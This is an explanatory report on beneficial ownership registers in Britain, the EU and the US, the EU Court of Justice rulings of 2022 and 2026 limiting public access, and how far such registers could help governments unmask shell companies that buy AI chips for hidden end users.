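# Beneficial ownership registers after the EU and US reversals, and their use for identifying front buyers of AI compute

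## What ownership registers record and why they might expose a front buyer

An ownership register is a government database of companies' beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a company, whether or not their names are on its shares. Britain, the member states of the European Union and many other countries keep one, mainly to help police, tax offices and banks trace money that criminals move through companies. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that combats money laundering, wrote rules for an American register in 2022. FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirements* (2022) reports that at least 30 countries already had a central register of some form and more than 100 had committed to reforms. Both the EU and the United States have since partly reversed course. The EU Court of Justice ended general public access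 in November 2022. The US Treasury exempted domestic companies from reporting in March 2025 and made the exemption permanent in August 2026.

Governments that restrict the sale of AI chips face the same problem banks have had for decades, which is that the company placing the order may be acting for somebody else. Ownership registers already exist and seem like a way to find out who that is.

### An invented purchase

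Suppose Calder Hosting Ltd, a company registered in England with a mailing address and bank account but no staff, orders 40 AI servers from an American distributor. Each server holds eight chips. All of Calder's shares are in the name of Anna Reid, who works for a firm that sets up companies. She holds them under a private agreement with Martin Doyle, who tells her how to vote and keeps any profit. Doyle is a director of Tarn Research, an AI developer abroad that cannot buy such chips without a US export licence. Tarn has paid Calder in advance for "hosting services", and the servers will go to Tarn.

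Reid is Calder's legal owner, the person formally recorded as holding the shares, and Doyle is its beneficial owner. This distinction is central to the work of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets the world's anti-money-laundering standards. FATF's *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership for Legal Persons* (2023) applies the term "beneficial owner" only to human beings, so a parent company or a trust cannot be one. A company may have several beneficial owners. In most small firms, the legal and beneficial owner are the same person.

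Reid is also a nominee, meaning she holds shares in her own name on another person's behalf. Nominees can also serve as directors. CFATF's *Nominee Arrangements* (2024), from FATF's Caribbean counterpart, calls the person who gives the instructions the nominator. Here the nominator is Doyle. A nominee is never the beneficial owner under FATF's rules. If Calder reported Reid as its beneficial owner, the report would be false even though her shareholding is genuine.

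Calder is a shell company, meaning it has no significant business or assets of its own. It is also a front buyer, because it buys for a party that it conceals from the seller. A front buyer need not be a shell. Calder would still be a front buyer if it ran a real hosting business and took this one order for Tarn on the side.

Tarn is the end user of the chips and owns no part of Calder. Money, a contract and Doyle connect the two companies, but an end user does not need a personal link like Doyle.

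### What an entry contains and who files it

The British register is a convenient model because its contents are open to anyone. British law calls beneficial owners "people with significant control", and the government's *Summary guidance for companies* (2025) lists what a company must report about each of them: name, date of birth, nationality, country of residence, service address, home address, the date the person gained control, and the legal test the person meets. Shareholdings and voting rights are recorded in bands, not exact figures: over 25% to 50%, over 50% to less than 75%, and 75% or more.

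If Calder filed honestly, its entry would therefore show Doyle in the top band, although none of the shares are in his name. The register has no field for what Calder buys, who pays it or who its customers are, so Tarn would not appear.

The company files the entry, not the owner. One of Calder's officers must identify the people with significant control, confirm their details with them and send the details to Companies House, the British company registrar, within 14 days. The same deadline applies to changes, and a company that has changed nothing for a year must confirm that the public record is still accurate. A company that cannot find out who controls it must file a notice explaining why the information is missing. Failing to provide accurate information without a reasonable excuse is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. The American scheme of 2022 put the duty on the company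 as well, and also required many companies to name the individuals who had filed their formation papers. FinCEN estimated that the first report would cost most companies $85.14.

### The 25% test and the control test

Most registers define a beneficial owner by two tests, and meeting either is enough. The ownership test looks at the size of a person's stake. FATF allows countries to set a threshold no higher than 25% and suggests a lower one where the risk is greater. Britain counts people with more than 25% of the shares or votes, while FinCEN's *Final Rule* (2026) keeps the American threshold at 25% or more. The law firm William Fry describes the current EU test as 25% plus one share. A new EU regulation changes this to 25% or more from 10 July 2027 (Hogan Lovells, *Changes in Beneficial Ownership rules under the new EU Anti-Money Laundering Regulation*) and will let the European Commission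 lower the threshold to 15% for high-risk companies. If four partners each held exactly a quarter of Calder, all four would count under the American test and none under the British one. Five partners with a fifth each would fall below the ordinary threshold in all three jurisdictions, and only a lowered threshold such as the 15% one would catch them by the size of their separate stakes. British rules do, however, add stakes together when their holders have agreed to vote jointly.

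A person can also hold a stake through other companies. The new EU method, set out in Better Regulation's text of *Article 52 Beneficial ownership through ownership interest*, multiplies the percentages along each chain and adds the results. If Doyle owned 60% of one holding company that owned 30% of Calder, and 40% of another that owned 20% of Calder, the first chain would give him 18% and the second 8%. Neither reaches the threshold alone, but together they make 26%, so Doyle would count as a beneficial owner.

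The control test covers people who run a company without owning much of it. In Britain, a person who can appoint or remove most of the board qualifies whatever their stake, and so does anyone with "significant influence or control". The government's *Statutory guidance on the meaning of “significant influence or control” over companies* (2026) gives the examples of someone outside the board who regularly directs a significant part of it, and a founder with few shares left whose voting advice the majority shareholders almost always follow. A person qualifies if they have a right to such influence, even if they never use it, or if they exercise the influence without a formal right. The American test is "substantial control". The EU's new definition, in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Article 53 Beneficial ownership through control* (2024), is the possibility of exercising significant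 influence and imposing relevant decisions. Better Regulation's *Article 51 Identification of beneficial owners for legal entities* adds that companies must look for control by other means in parallel with ownership, even if they have already found a large shareholder.

Trading with a company does not normally count as controlling it. The British guidance exempts suppliers, customers and lenders, unless the relationship differs materially from the usual kind. Calder's entry would therefore not mention Tarn if Tarn were an ordinary customer, but it ought to name any Tarn manager who regularly told Calder's board what to buy.

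### Collecting, verifying, storing and showing

Having a beneficial ownership register involves at least four tasks, and a government can do any of them well while neglecting the rest.

Collecting ownership data means obliging companies to hand it over. Verifying means checking it, which FATF divides into checks on identity and checks on status. An identity check establishes that a named person exists and is who they claim to be. A status check establishes that the person holds the rights in question and uses them on their own behalf, without instructions from an undisclosed third party. Anna Reid would pass an identity check with her passport, and only a status check could reveal Doyle. Britain began collecting ownership data years before it checked identities. By October 2026, people with significant control also had to verify their identity with Companies House (ICAEW, *Who is a person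 of significant control?*, 2026).

Storing ownership records matters because investigators often arrive late. A shell company may exist for a single shipment, and investigators may not ask who owned it until two years later. FATF notes the value of historical records for this reason. Governments can also delete data they have already collected, as the United States plans to do with earlier filings.

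Registers can differ in who may see their records. Access can be limited to police and other authorities, or extended to obliged entities, which are businesses such as banks and notaries that anti-money-laundering law requires to check their customers. It can also include outsiders with a recognised reason (the EU's "legitimate interest"), or anyone at all. The 2022 EU ruling concerned public access and left companies' duty to report in place.

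### From the Panama Papers to the American Act

On 3 April 2016 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) and its partners began publishing the Panama Papers, a leak from the Panamanian law firm Mossack Fonseca, one of the world's largest creators of shell companies. The files covered 214,488 offshore entities connected to people in more than 200 countries and territories (ICIJ 2016). ICIJ later put the leak at more than 11.5 million records, which revealed the offshore holdings of more than 140 politicians and public officials. The IMF's *Unmasking Control* lists the Panama Papers among the leaks that moved beneficial ownership to the front of the international agenda.

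The first register laws were passed before the leak. British companies had to keep registers of their controllers from 6 April 2016, three days after the first stories, under an Act that Parliament had passed the year before. They began filing at Companies House on 30 June, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. In May 2015 the EU's fourth anti-money-laundering directive required every member state to set up a register open to authorities and obliged entities. Others could get access only if they showed a legitimate interest, which the directive did not define. A fifth directive in 2018 dropped that condition and opened the registers to everyone. Transparency International EU's *Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers in the European Union* (2026) reports that in 2018 the organisation's Czech branch used Slovakia's register, without a leak or police powers, to identify the Czech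 prime minister as the sole beneficiary of a large agricultural company.

The United States adopted a register later. American banks had collected beneficial owners' names since May 2018, but only from companies that opened an account, and most states didn't require this information when someone formed a company. Congress enacted the Corporate Transparency Act over President Trump's veto on 1 January 2021. Reporting began on 1 January 2024, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*. FinCEN designed the register for law enforcement, intelligence agencies, regulators and financial institutions, and tens of millions of companies had to report until the 2025 exemption.

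### Why a compute control regime would look behind the buyer

Compute here means AI chips, the servers that hold them and rented time on them. US export controls on chips rely largely on the seller, who has to check each customer's name against government lists of restricted organisations. Calder Hosting is new and appears on no list, so a search for its name finds nothing, but a search that included Martin Doyle and his other directorships might find a match. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, observe that compliance depends largely on exporters knowing their end users, and that buyers who want to evade the controls often hide behind shell companies. Exporters now mostly gather documents and occasionally check a local business registry. For high-risk orders, Avellar and Grunewald propose that exporters also collect beneficial owners' names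 and percentage holdings, and attest to the government that they have verified them.

Rented computing time raises the same difficulty, although as of July 2026 US export rules did not directly regulate it. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed that cloud companies identify every beneficial owner of their largest AI customers and check the information against government registries. It identified shell companies as a likely way to evade such a scheme. It predicted that the American reporting duty, due to take effect a few months later, would reduce this risk but not remove it, because advanced AI is so valuable to those who would hide their ownership.

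An international agreement to limit AI development would need the same knowledge on a larger scale, because each party would want assurance that nobody was running a secret project. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If Calder's 320 chips were H100s, the order would be twenty times the limit and cost about $10 million at that price, which a shell company with a wealthy backer could easily afford. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes a chip registry that would record the new owner and location after every sale. After this sale, the registry would list Calder as the new owner. *Verification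 methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that governments track payments for AI hardware, and lists shell corporations among the ways to defeat that method.

### The argument in five premises

Ownership registers promise to supply the missing step from the company on the order form to the people behind it. The case for relying on them has five premises:

1. **The register covers the buyer.** Calder belongs to a class of companies that must report their beneficial owners, in a country that keeps a register.
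2. **The entry is true.** It names Doyle rather than Reid, and it is up to date when the order comes in.
3. **The investigator can see it.** Whoever has to check the buyer, be it the distributor's compliance staff, an export-control officer, a treaty inspector or a journalist, can get the entry in time to act on it.
4. **The owner's identity reveals the hidden party.** Once the investigator has Doyle's name, it leads to Tarn.
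5. **All this lasts as long as the control regime does.** The register's coverage, access and stored data survive courts, elections and changes of policy. This is durability, and for a treaty like the one that Scher and colleagues propose it could mean decades.

If all five hold, an investigator can trace the name "Calder Hosting Ltd" on an invoice to Tarn Research, and a control regime can count on registers to expose front buyers. If any one fails, the register alone will not be enough to identify Tarn Research.

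## Public access and privacy in the EU Court of Justice rulings of 2022 and 2026

In 2021, anyone could look up a Luxembourg company's beneficial owner online, because EU law required every member state to allow such public access. On 22 November 2022, the EU Court of Justice declared that requirement invalid in WM and Sovim v Luxembourg Business Registers (joined cases C-37/20 and C-601/20), because it intruded too far on owners' privacy. In September 2026, the Court applied similar reasoning to a national law in Jautiva. Both rulings bear on whether those who have to check a compute buyer can see its entry in the register.

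### Two companies that asked for secrecy

The 2018 directive that opened the registers let member states hide an owner's details in exceptional circumstances. The recitals reproduced in the EU Court of Justice ruling *WM v Luxembourg Business Registers* (2022) mention a disproportionate risk of fraud, kidnapping, blackmail, extortion, harassment, violence or intimidation. Two companies asked Luxembourg Business Registers, which runs the country's register, to hide their owners' details under this rule, and it refused both.

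One of the companies in the 2022 case was a private property company that the Court called YO. Its owner, WM, also ran several other businesses, according to *Domstolens dom* (2022), the Swedish text of the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment. WM claimed to travel often to politically unstable, high-crime countries and to risk kidnapping or even death there if the ownership became public. The registry replied that this was neither exceptional nor one of the listed risks.

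The other company, Sovim SA, argued that publishing an owner's identity breached the rights to privacy and data protection, and that nobody had shown how access without any checks would help to find money launderers. It argued only as a fallback that its owner faced a particular danger.

A Luxembourg district court paused both cases and sent questions to the EU Court, which interprets EU law for national courts and can declare EU legislation invalid. The EU Court first considered Sovim's objection of principle and upheld it, so it did not need to decide which dangers justify an exemption or whether WM faced any of them.

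Sovim challenged the words "any member of the general public" in one article of the 2018 directive, which opened the registers to everyone. The 2015 directive had required outsiders to show a legitimate interest. Under the 2018 directive, the public could see at least the owner's name, month and year of birth, nationality, country of residence, and the nature and extent of their interest in the company. Member states could publish more, and Luxembourg added the day and place of birth but withheld home addresses and identification numbers from the public.

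### Why publication was a serious interference

The Court of Justice decided the case under two articles of the Charter of Fundamental Rights, the EU's bill of rights. Article 7 protects private and family life, and Article 8 protects personal data. The Court held that publishing ownership data interferes with both rights, even when the data concern someone's business life. Under its earlier case law, passing personal data to a third party is an interference whatever the recipient does with them. It makes little difference whether the data are sensitive or whether anyone was inconvenienced.

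The Court classed public access as a serious interference with both rights, according to eucrim, a journal of European criminal law. The judges reasoned that a reader could use the register to profile a person's wealth and the sectors, countries and companies in which that person had invested. The number of potential readers was unlimited, and some would be curious about an owner's finances for reasons unconnected with crime. Readers could also keep and share what they found, which might leave an owner with no effective defence against misuse.

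The Charter allows even a serious interference with rights if it passes a series of tests, and public access passed the first four.

| Test | What it asks | Result in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Legality | Does legislation define the limit on the right? | Passed: the directive named the readers, listed the main data and set conditions for exemptions |
| Essence | Does the core of the right survive? | Passed: registers could hold only data relevant to the directive's aims, and EU data protection law applied to them |
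| Aim | Does the measure pursue a recognised general interest? | Passed: preventing money laundering and terrorist financing can justify even serious interferences |
| Suitability | Can the measure contribute to that aim? | Passed: openness makes companies less useful to criminals |
| Necessity | Would something less intrusive work as well? | Failed |
| Proportionality in the strict sense | Does the benefit outweigh the interference, with enough protection against abuse? | Failed |

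The Council, which represents the member states' governments, tried to add transparency itself to the aims, but the judges refused. They explained that the principle of transparency in the EU treaties helps citizens take part in public decisions and hold officials to account, and that it mainly concerns public bodies and public money. Publishing the names of people who own private companies has no such connection. A government that wants an open register must therefore justify it by the harm it prevents.

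### Where public access failed

The EU institutions said they dropped the legitimate-interest condition because member states had no common definition of the term, which had caused practical difficulties. The Commission had concluded in its impact assessment that removing the condition was the best solution. At the hearing, the judges asked whether the Commission had considered proposing a uniform definition instead. The Commission answered that it had, but that the concept was hard to define legally and would remain hard to apply even with a definition, which might lead to arbitrary decisions.

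The Court rejected this argument. Access Info, which campaigns for the right to information, quotes the Court as saying that such difficulty "cannot justify the EU legislature providing for access by the general public". Difficulty in drafting a narrower rule is a reason to put more work into the draft, but it does not make the wider rule necessary.

Parliament, the Council and the Commission also argued that public access deterred criminals, widened scrutiny and helped investigators, including those outside the EU, and that nothing else would have these effects. The Court of Justice responded by considering each group expected to benefit according to the directive's preamble. It held that journalists and civil society organisations working against money laundering already have a legitimate interest, as do people who may do business with a company. Authorities and banks either had access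 by other routes or could claim the same interest. The judges did not dispute the preamble's statement that public access "can contribute" to fighting the misuse of companies, but a measure can be helpful without being strictly necessary.

This reasoning is weakest on deterrence. The Court's test was whether a less intrusive measure could reasonably achieve the aim just as effectively. In assessing suitability, it had accepted that public access makes companies less attractive to launderers. But it then considered each group of users separately and never examined whether a register open only to vetted users would deter criminals as much as one anyone could search. It held only that the benefits of opening the registers did not offset the much greater intrusion.

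On the last test, the institutions relied on the safeguards in the directive. States could exempt owners in danger, let owners know who had looked them up, and require readers to register online. The judges held that the main safeguards, registration and exemptions, could not in themselves show a fair balance or protect people adequately against abuse, because both were optional.

The Court also found the data list too loosely worded. The directive entitled the public to "at least" the listed items, so states could publish further data that it did not clearly identify. This is in some tension with the essence test, where the Court had accepted that only relevant data could enter the register. The Court also observed that fighting money laundering is primarily the job of public authorities and obliged entities, which weakens the case for making the public a general watchdog.

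### The Advocate General would have kept the registers open

In major cases an advocate general, an independent lawyer at the Court, first delivers a non-binding opinion. Giovanni Pitruzzella delivered the opinion in this case on 20 January 2022, ten months before the judgment, and took a much milder view of publication than the judges did. Zigo (2023), in *CJEU*, compares the opinion and the judgment closely. Pitruzzella considered the interference moderate because the data were few and not particularly sensitive, and gave no direct insight into anyone's intimate life. He also thought transparency could extend to private businesses whose activities affect the fundamental interests of society.

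Advocate General Pitruzzella and the Court disagreed most sharply over whether it was necessary to abolish the legitimate-interest condition. According to Agence Europe's *Court of Justice Advocate General validates EU law on public access*, Pitruzzella found this strictly necessary, but the Court later rejected the change. Wahl (2022), in *AG Opinion on Public Access to Information on Beneficial Owners*, reported that Pitruzzella nevertheless proposed declaring the directive partly invalid, because its open-ended data list let states publish more than the minimum.

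Pitruzzella would also have turned optional safeguards into duties. States would have had to know who was consulting the register and tell the owner where the owner's rights required it. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the opinion, *Prévention du blanchiment de capitaux et protection de la vie privée* (2022), states would also have had to restrict public access where it exposed an owner to a disproportionate risk. Everyone could still have searched the register, but only under their own names and for a fixed set of facts. Some countries already came close to this. Zigo lists Germany, Luxembourg, Spain and Austria among those that required registration before the ruling, while Denmark, Romania and Slovakia let people search without it.

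Pitruzzella's version would have had a drawback for investigators that the fully open registers did not have. If Martin Doyle could find out that a chip distributor or a reporter had looked up Calder, he would have time to move the order to another company.

### What the ruling left in place

The Court of Justice annulled only the duty to open the registers to the general public. Companies still had to report their owners. Public authorities and financial intelligence units (the agencies that receive reports of suspicious transactions) kept unrestricted access. Obliged entities could still use the registers for customer due diligence, which means checking who their customers are and who owns them.

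The ruling also did not affect the older commercial registers, in which companies publish the names of their directors and other legal representatives. The Commission had cited a 2017 judgment on those registers to support its case, but the Court found the judgment irrelevant because the two kinds of disclosure differ in purpose and in the personal data they cover. If Calder were a Luxembourg company, a distributor could therefore still find its directors' names, though probably not Doyle's name.

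Paragraph 74 of the judgment mattered most to people outside government. It recognises that the press and civil society organisations connected with preventing and combating money laundering and terrorist financing have a legitimate interest in beneficial ownership information. Unusually, the Court restated the point on LinkedIn in early December 2022. The Irish Times' *Amendment needed following ECJ’s ruling on corporate transparency* (2023) observed that people may have other legitimate reasons for wanting the information.

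The same paragraph covers people who want to know who owns a company because they may do business with it. An AI chip distributor with an order from a Luxembourg Calder fits that description well. But the judges stated a principle and left the procedure to legislators and registrars, so the distributor would still need a registrar to accept its reason and answer before the delivery date. The *FAQ* from OCCRP, an international network of investigative journalists, raised the same worry for reporters, noting that nobody knew how their recognised interest would work in practice.

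### Objections to the ruling

Open Ownership, which helps governments build registers, argues in its *Statement on Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) judgement* that owning a company is not an inherently private matter. The Court's case law went against this argument well before 2022. Zigo points to a 2010 ruling against publishing the recipients of EU farm subsidies and an August 2022 ruling on the published declarations of interests of people who receive public funds in Lithuania. The Court put privacy first in both cases, even though the data had a link to public money that most private companies lack. Open Ownership's point works better as an argument that the intrusion on privacy is small. Pitruzzella accepted that the Charter protects owners' data and still considered the intrusion modest.

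Other critics ask what harm the registers have actually done, and the judgment is open to this challenge. The Court required the institutions to prove that public access was strictly necessary, but it judged the seriousness of the interference by what readers could do with the data. It cited no case of a criminal using a register to choose a victim, and it did not test WM's fears. Tax Justice Network's *Privacy Washing and Beneficial Ownership Transparency* (2024) addresses the claims about increased harm and crime in a chapter entitled "Dismantling the weaponisation of privacy".

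The reply is that the burden of proof lies with whoever limits a fundamental right. An owner can object to publication without first suffering harm such as kidnapping, and nobody can recall data that thousands of strangers have copied. This is a good answer on whether there was an interference, but a less satisfying one on how serious it was, because the Court then weighed that seriousness against the benefits. Evidence of how often open registers had led to harm would have been relevant there.

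A more practical objection is that Europe had already tried access by legitimate interest, and it had worked poorly. According to Open Ownership's *Striking a balance*, restrictive procedures under the 2015 rules kept journalists and civil society groups from getting the data or from using them effectively. Registrars struggled to decide who counted as a journalist. Transparency International's *Legitimate interest 2.0* warned that deciding requests case by case would waste reporters' and officials' time, and urged the EU to grant media and civil society general access instead.

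Defenders of the ruling accept that it makes access less convenient. Zigo cites Magdalena Brewczyńska's argument that the relevant public can still gain access by showing a legitimate interest, and Mathias Siems's view that unrestricted online disclosure may have gone too far. Transparency International's proposal is also compatible with the judgment, because the Court required a reason for access, and nothing in its reasoning prevents a law from permanently recognising a journalist's reason. The failures before 2018 are therefore evidence against badly designed access rules more than against the ruling. Whether the EU's newer rules avoid those failures is a separate question.

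Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Public Beneficial Ownership* contends that the Court overlooked what public access adds. It cites reporters who used the registers to uncover Luxembourg companies in which Italian mafia figures hid money, Serbian political insiders doing business with criminals, and property held by the children of Russian oligarchs. All of these findings came from journalists, whose access the Court expressly supported, so they are little evidence for opening the registers to everyone. They do show the value of searching freely, because a reporter who doesn't yet know which company matters can hardly explain to a registrar why each one might.

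### Jautiva and the Latvian shareholder register

Latvia published details of every shareholder in its public limited companies, with no minimum stake, which was more than EU law had ever required. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, *EU law does not require the disclosure of information* (2026), the data for each individual included a name, a contact address, an email address, and either a national identification number or a date of birth and identity document details. They also included the number, class and nominal value of the shares and the votes attached to them. Anyone could download the whole set without giving a name.

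Seventeen minority shareholders in one company relied on the 2022 ruling to challenge the law before Latvia's Constitutional Court. That court referred four questions to the EU Court in November 2024, according to the Council of the European Union's *Case before the Court of Justice* (2025). The case is C-798/24, "Jautiva", a made-up name that identifies none of the parties.

Advocate General Rimvydas Norkus sided with the shareholders in December 2025, according to MLex (2025). Campaigners hoped the judges would not follow him. The Financial Transparency Coalition's *Public Access to Shareholder Registries in Europe Is Under Threat* (2026), published in June, argued that open shareholder data help people hold owners accountable for environmental damage, human rights abuses and tax abuse.

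On 3 September 2026, the Court held that the EU's company law directive does not require states to disclose all shareholders, so Latvia could not present its law as an EU requirement. It then assessed the law under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, and considered the aims that the Latvian court had identified. Using reasoning similar to that of its 2022 ruling, the Court found that publication had a basis in law and left the essence of the rights intact, but was a serious interference because an unlimited number of people could profile an investor's wealth and keep the data.

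One of Latvia's aims was a transparent business environment that would protect people who deal with companies. The Court of Justice saw no useful purpose in naming small shareholders to achieve this, so the law failed even the suitability test, which public access had passed in 2022.

Latvia also wanted the law to prevent money laundering, terrorist financing and the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction, and to provide the information needed to enforce sanctions. The Court found publication neither necessary nor proportionate for any of these aims, since less intrusive means were available. Latvia could limit access to people with a legitimate interest or, for sanctions, publish only the shareholders named on a sanctions list. The Court also criticised the lack of safeguards, in particular that users could download the data anonymously and in bulk.

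### Registers that stay open by national choice

After the 2022 ruling, a government could still argue that it was free to keep its ownership register open to the public, because the Court had struck down the EU requirement for public access but had not forbidden states to allow it under their own laws. Sovim had also asked whether public access breached the GDPR, but the Court did not answer because it no longer needed to.

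Jautiva takes away much of that freedom. The GDPR binds every member state, and this time the Court applied it to a purely national decision to publish. The Latvian court must decide the case in line with the ruling, which also binds other EU courts facing a similar issue. Stephen Abbott-Pugh, a specialist in company registers quoted in Kyckr's *CJEU Shareholder Data Opinion*, had warned after Norkus's opinion that the case could set a precedent for the whole EU. COBALT, the law firm that represented the shareholders, welcomed the judgment as a clear line on public access to personal data.

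A state with an open ownership register can argue that its case differs from the Latvian one. The Latvian law exposed people with a few shares and no influence, while an ownership register normally covers only those who hold a large stake or control the company. Its public entries also tend to contain less information. A government could strengthen its position by publishing a short, fixed list of facts, requiring readers to identify themselves, blocking bulk downloads and granting exemptions to owners in danger.

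Even so, the outlook for such registers is poor. The 2022 judgment concerned beneficial owners, whose data these states publish, and the Court found that showing those data to everybody was not strictly necessary. Better safeguards would help with the final balance, but they would not answer the earlier question of why access for people with a legitimate interest would be insufficient. Neither ruling decides whether a carefully limited national register is lawful, but a government defending one would need evidence that restricted access had failed. The EU institutions did not persuade the Court of this in 2022. Neither judgment binds Britain, which is outside the EU, so the real Calder's entry would stay public.

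### Whether a compute-security purpose would fare better

Neither case involved AI chips, so how the Court would treat a law aimed at compute purchases has to be inferred from the tests it applied. A carefully drafted law that published the beneficial owners of all companies in a member state to expose front buyers of AI chips could pass the legality test. Keeping advanced chips from a foreign weapons programme would probably count as a general interest, and publication could plausibly help, because somebody might recognise Doyle's name.

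The necessity requirement would again be the obstacle to public access. The people who most need to look up Calder are the distributor's compliance staff, export-control officers and perhaps treaty inspectors. They can all identify themselves and state a reason, so a government can give them access without also giving it to Doyle's neighbours. The Court's remark that fighting money laundering is chiefly a task for authorities and obliged entities applies at least as well to export controls.

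The gravity of an aim counts mainly when judges weigh a measure's benefit against its intrusion. It does not show that a less intrusive measure would fail, so supporters of publication could not establish necessity just by arguing that the stakes are higher than in money laundering. Latvia lost on both necessity and proportionality even though it had invoked weapons of mass destruction.

A narrower law might do better if it published only the owners of companies that buy more than a set number of AI chips. This would affect far fewer people and tie the disclosure closely to the danger. The state would still have to explain what the general public could do with the names that officials, sellers and accredited researchers could not. The best available answer is that front companies are hard to spot and outsiders sometimes notice what officials miss, but the Court gave a similar argument little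 weight in 2022.

For sanctions, the Court suggested publishing information only about people on official lists. This would be of little use for identifying front buyers, which work because the people in their records are not on any list.

The case for restricted access on compute-security grounds is much stronger. Sellers can already cite paragraph 74 because they are prospective trading partners. A researcher who tracks chip smuggling has a weaker claim, since the paragraph ties the interest of the press and civil society to money laundering and terrorist financing. Export-control officers may also have difficulty, because governments set up these registers to fight financial crime, and the GDPR forbids using personal data in ways incompatible with the purpose for which they were collected. A legislature that wants its register to support compute controls would be wise to write that purpose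 into the law and name who may search the register for that purpose, including any foreign inspectors.

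## Access for those with a legitimate interest in the EU since the ruling

After the 2022 ruling, each member state at first decided for itself how to give register access to people with a legitimate interest. The EU then set common rules in Directive (EU) 2024/1640, its sixth anti-money-laundering directive. By the July 2026 deadline, only a third of the member states had told the European Commission that their laws fully complied.

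### Closures and obstacles after the ruling

At least eight countries suspended public access immediately after the judgment, according to Transparency International EU. The closures also shut out the journalists and civil society groups whose interest the Court had just recognised. According to Ombudsman Malta's *Alleged lack of legitimate interest to access Register of Beneficial Owners* (2026), the Maltese business registry restricted its register to authorities and "subject persons" (the Maltese term for obliged entities), and a would-be user complained to the ombudsman.

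Fourteen member states formally kept their registers open, but users often had to identify themselves, pay a fee and download records one at a time. Transparency International EU describes these barriers as widespread before 2022, so the ruling did not create them.

By September 2025, fourteen countries had a procedure for giving access to people with a legitimate interest. Transparency International tested each one by applying, and its *Countdown to new EU beneficial ownership rules* describes very uneven results. Sweden granted access instantly to a user with an electronic ID, and Belgium answered in under a week. France and Austria took about 20 days. Germany had still not replied to a request from March 2025. Spain's electronic login did not work, and the organisation's Spanish branch, which applied separately, waited about six months.

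Ireland and Hungary refused access. The Irish registrar replied the same day that the request failed to link the company to convicted individuals or to assets in high-risk countries. Hungary took four months to reply and wanted proof of close ties to the company, such as legal, business or family ones. A chip distributor might pass the Hungarian test because it has a business tie to its customer, but it would probably fail the Irish one, since a new front company is useful precisely because nobody connected with it has a conviction.

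Even successful applicants met obstacles. Nearly all the online portals required a national or EU electronic ID, which excluded most users from outside the EU. Lithuania's application form for general access had more than 20 questions. Six countries charged nothing, Germany charged €1.65 plus tax for an extract, and Finland charged €200 for a general access agreement. No country supplied historical data, so a user could not find out who owned a company when it received a shipment.

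One organisation's requests are a small sample, but a freelance reporter or a server distributor would probably have had less success, because a well-known anti-corruption group is about as easy a case as a registrar will get.

### Who may see the registers under the 2024 directive

The new directive gives public authorities the widest access. Article 11, reproduced in Springlex's *General rules regarding access to beneficial ownership registers by competent authorities* (2024), entitles "competent authorities" to immediate, direct, unfiltered and free access. These are mainly financial intelligence units, anti-money-laundering supervisors, and bodies that investigate money laundering, the crimes that produce the laundered money, or terrorist financing. Tax offices, national authorities that implement EU sanctions, and EU bodies such as Europol have the same access.

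Obliged entities must have "timely" access when they carry out customer due diligence, and a state may charge them for it.

Everyone else comes under Article 12, set out in Springlex's *Specific access rules to beneficial ownership registers for persons with legitimate interest* (2024). An applicant must have a legitimate interest in preventing or combating money laundering, its predicate offences or terrorist financing. The article presumes this interest for ten categories of applicant, six of which could matter for a compute purchase:

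- journalists whose work is connected with fighting those crimes
- civil society organisations and academics with the same connection
- people and companies likely to do business with the company, who want to keep the deal clear of those crimes
- businesses outside the EU whose own anti-money-laundering law requires them to check a customer
- foreign counterparts of the EU's anti-money-laundering authorities, for a specific case
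- providers of anti-money-laundering products, who may supply them only to obliged entities and competent authorities

States must also consider other applicants case by case, but those applicants have to show an interest in fighting the same crimes. None of the ten categories mentions export controls or computing.

A successful applicant sees the owner's name, month and year of birth, nationality, country of residence, and the nature and extent of the stake. Journalists, civil society organisations and foreign authorities also get a description of the ownership structure and historical data, including data on companies dissolved in the previous five years. The historical data would help a reporter who hears of a shipment after the shell company behind it has closed. The directive does not guarantee this additional information to prospective business partners.

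According to Springlex's *Central beneficial ownership registers* (2024), a company's data are held in the register of the country where it was created, so a British company that orders servers in Germany will not be in the German register. The registers must also hold information on nominee arrangements. Authorities with unfiltered access should be able to see this information, but it is not on the list of data available to applicants with a legitimate interest.

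### Applications, refusals and exemptions

Article 13, in Springlex's *Procedure for the verification and mutual recognition of a legitimate interest* (2024), requires registrars to consider the applicant's function or occupation and their connection with the company in question. Journalists and civil society organisations need to show only their function or occupation.

Since 10 November 2026, registrars have had to answer within 12 working days. They may add 12 more during a sudden surge of requests and another 12 if the surge continues. Asking the applicant for further documents adds seven working days. With every extension, a first answer could lawfully take 43 working days, or nearly nine weeks.

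An approved applicant receives a certificate that lasts three years, and the registrar must answer that person's later requests within seven working days. Registrars in other member states must accept the certificate as proof of the holder's occupation. They can still ask a business partner to show a connection with the particular company, and they need not recognise extra categories created by another state. Under Article 14, in Better Regulation's text, the Commission must produce standard application forms and procedures for this mutual recognition.

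States may charge applicants only what is strictly necessary to keep the data accurate and available, and the fee must not undermine effective access. Finland's €200 agreement looks hard to justify under that rule, although the directive sets no maximum.

A registrar may refuse an applicant who has not supplied the required documents or shown a legitimate interest. It may also refuse if it has a reasonable concern that the applicant will use the data for something unconnected with money laundering, its predicate offences or terrorist financing. It may refuse an applicant outside the EU if sending them the data would breach the GDPR. The registrar must give reasons, and the applicant can challenge them.

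Owners can also ask for an exemption. Under Article 15 (Springlex, *Exceptions to the access rules to beneficial ownership registers*, 2024), states must hide some or all of an owner's details if access would create a disproportionate risk of the harms listed in the 2018 directive, such as kidnapping, or if the owner is a minor or legally incapable. Officials must examine each case in detail and confirm that the risk exists. An exemption blocks access for applicants with a legitimate interest and most obliged entities, but authorities with Article 11 access can still see everything.

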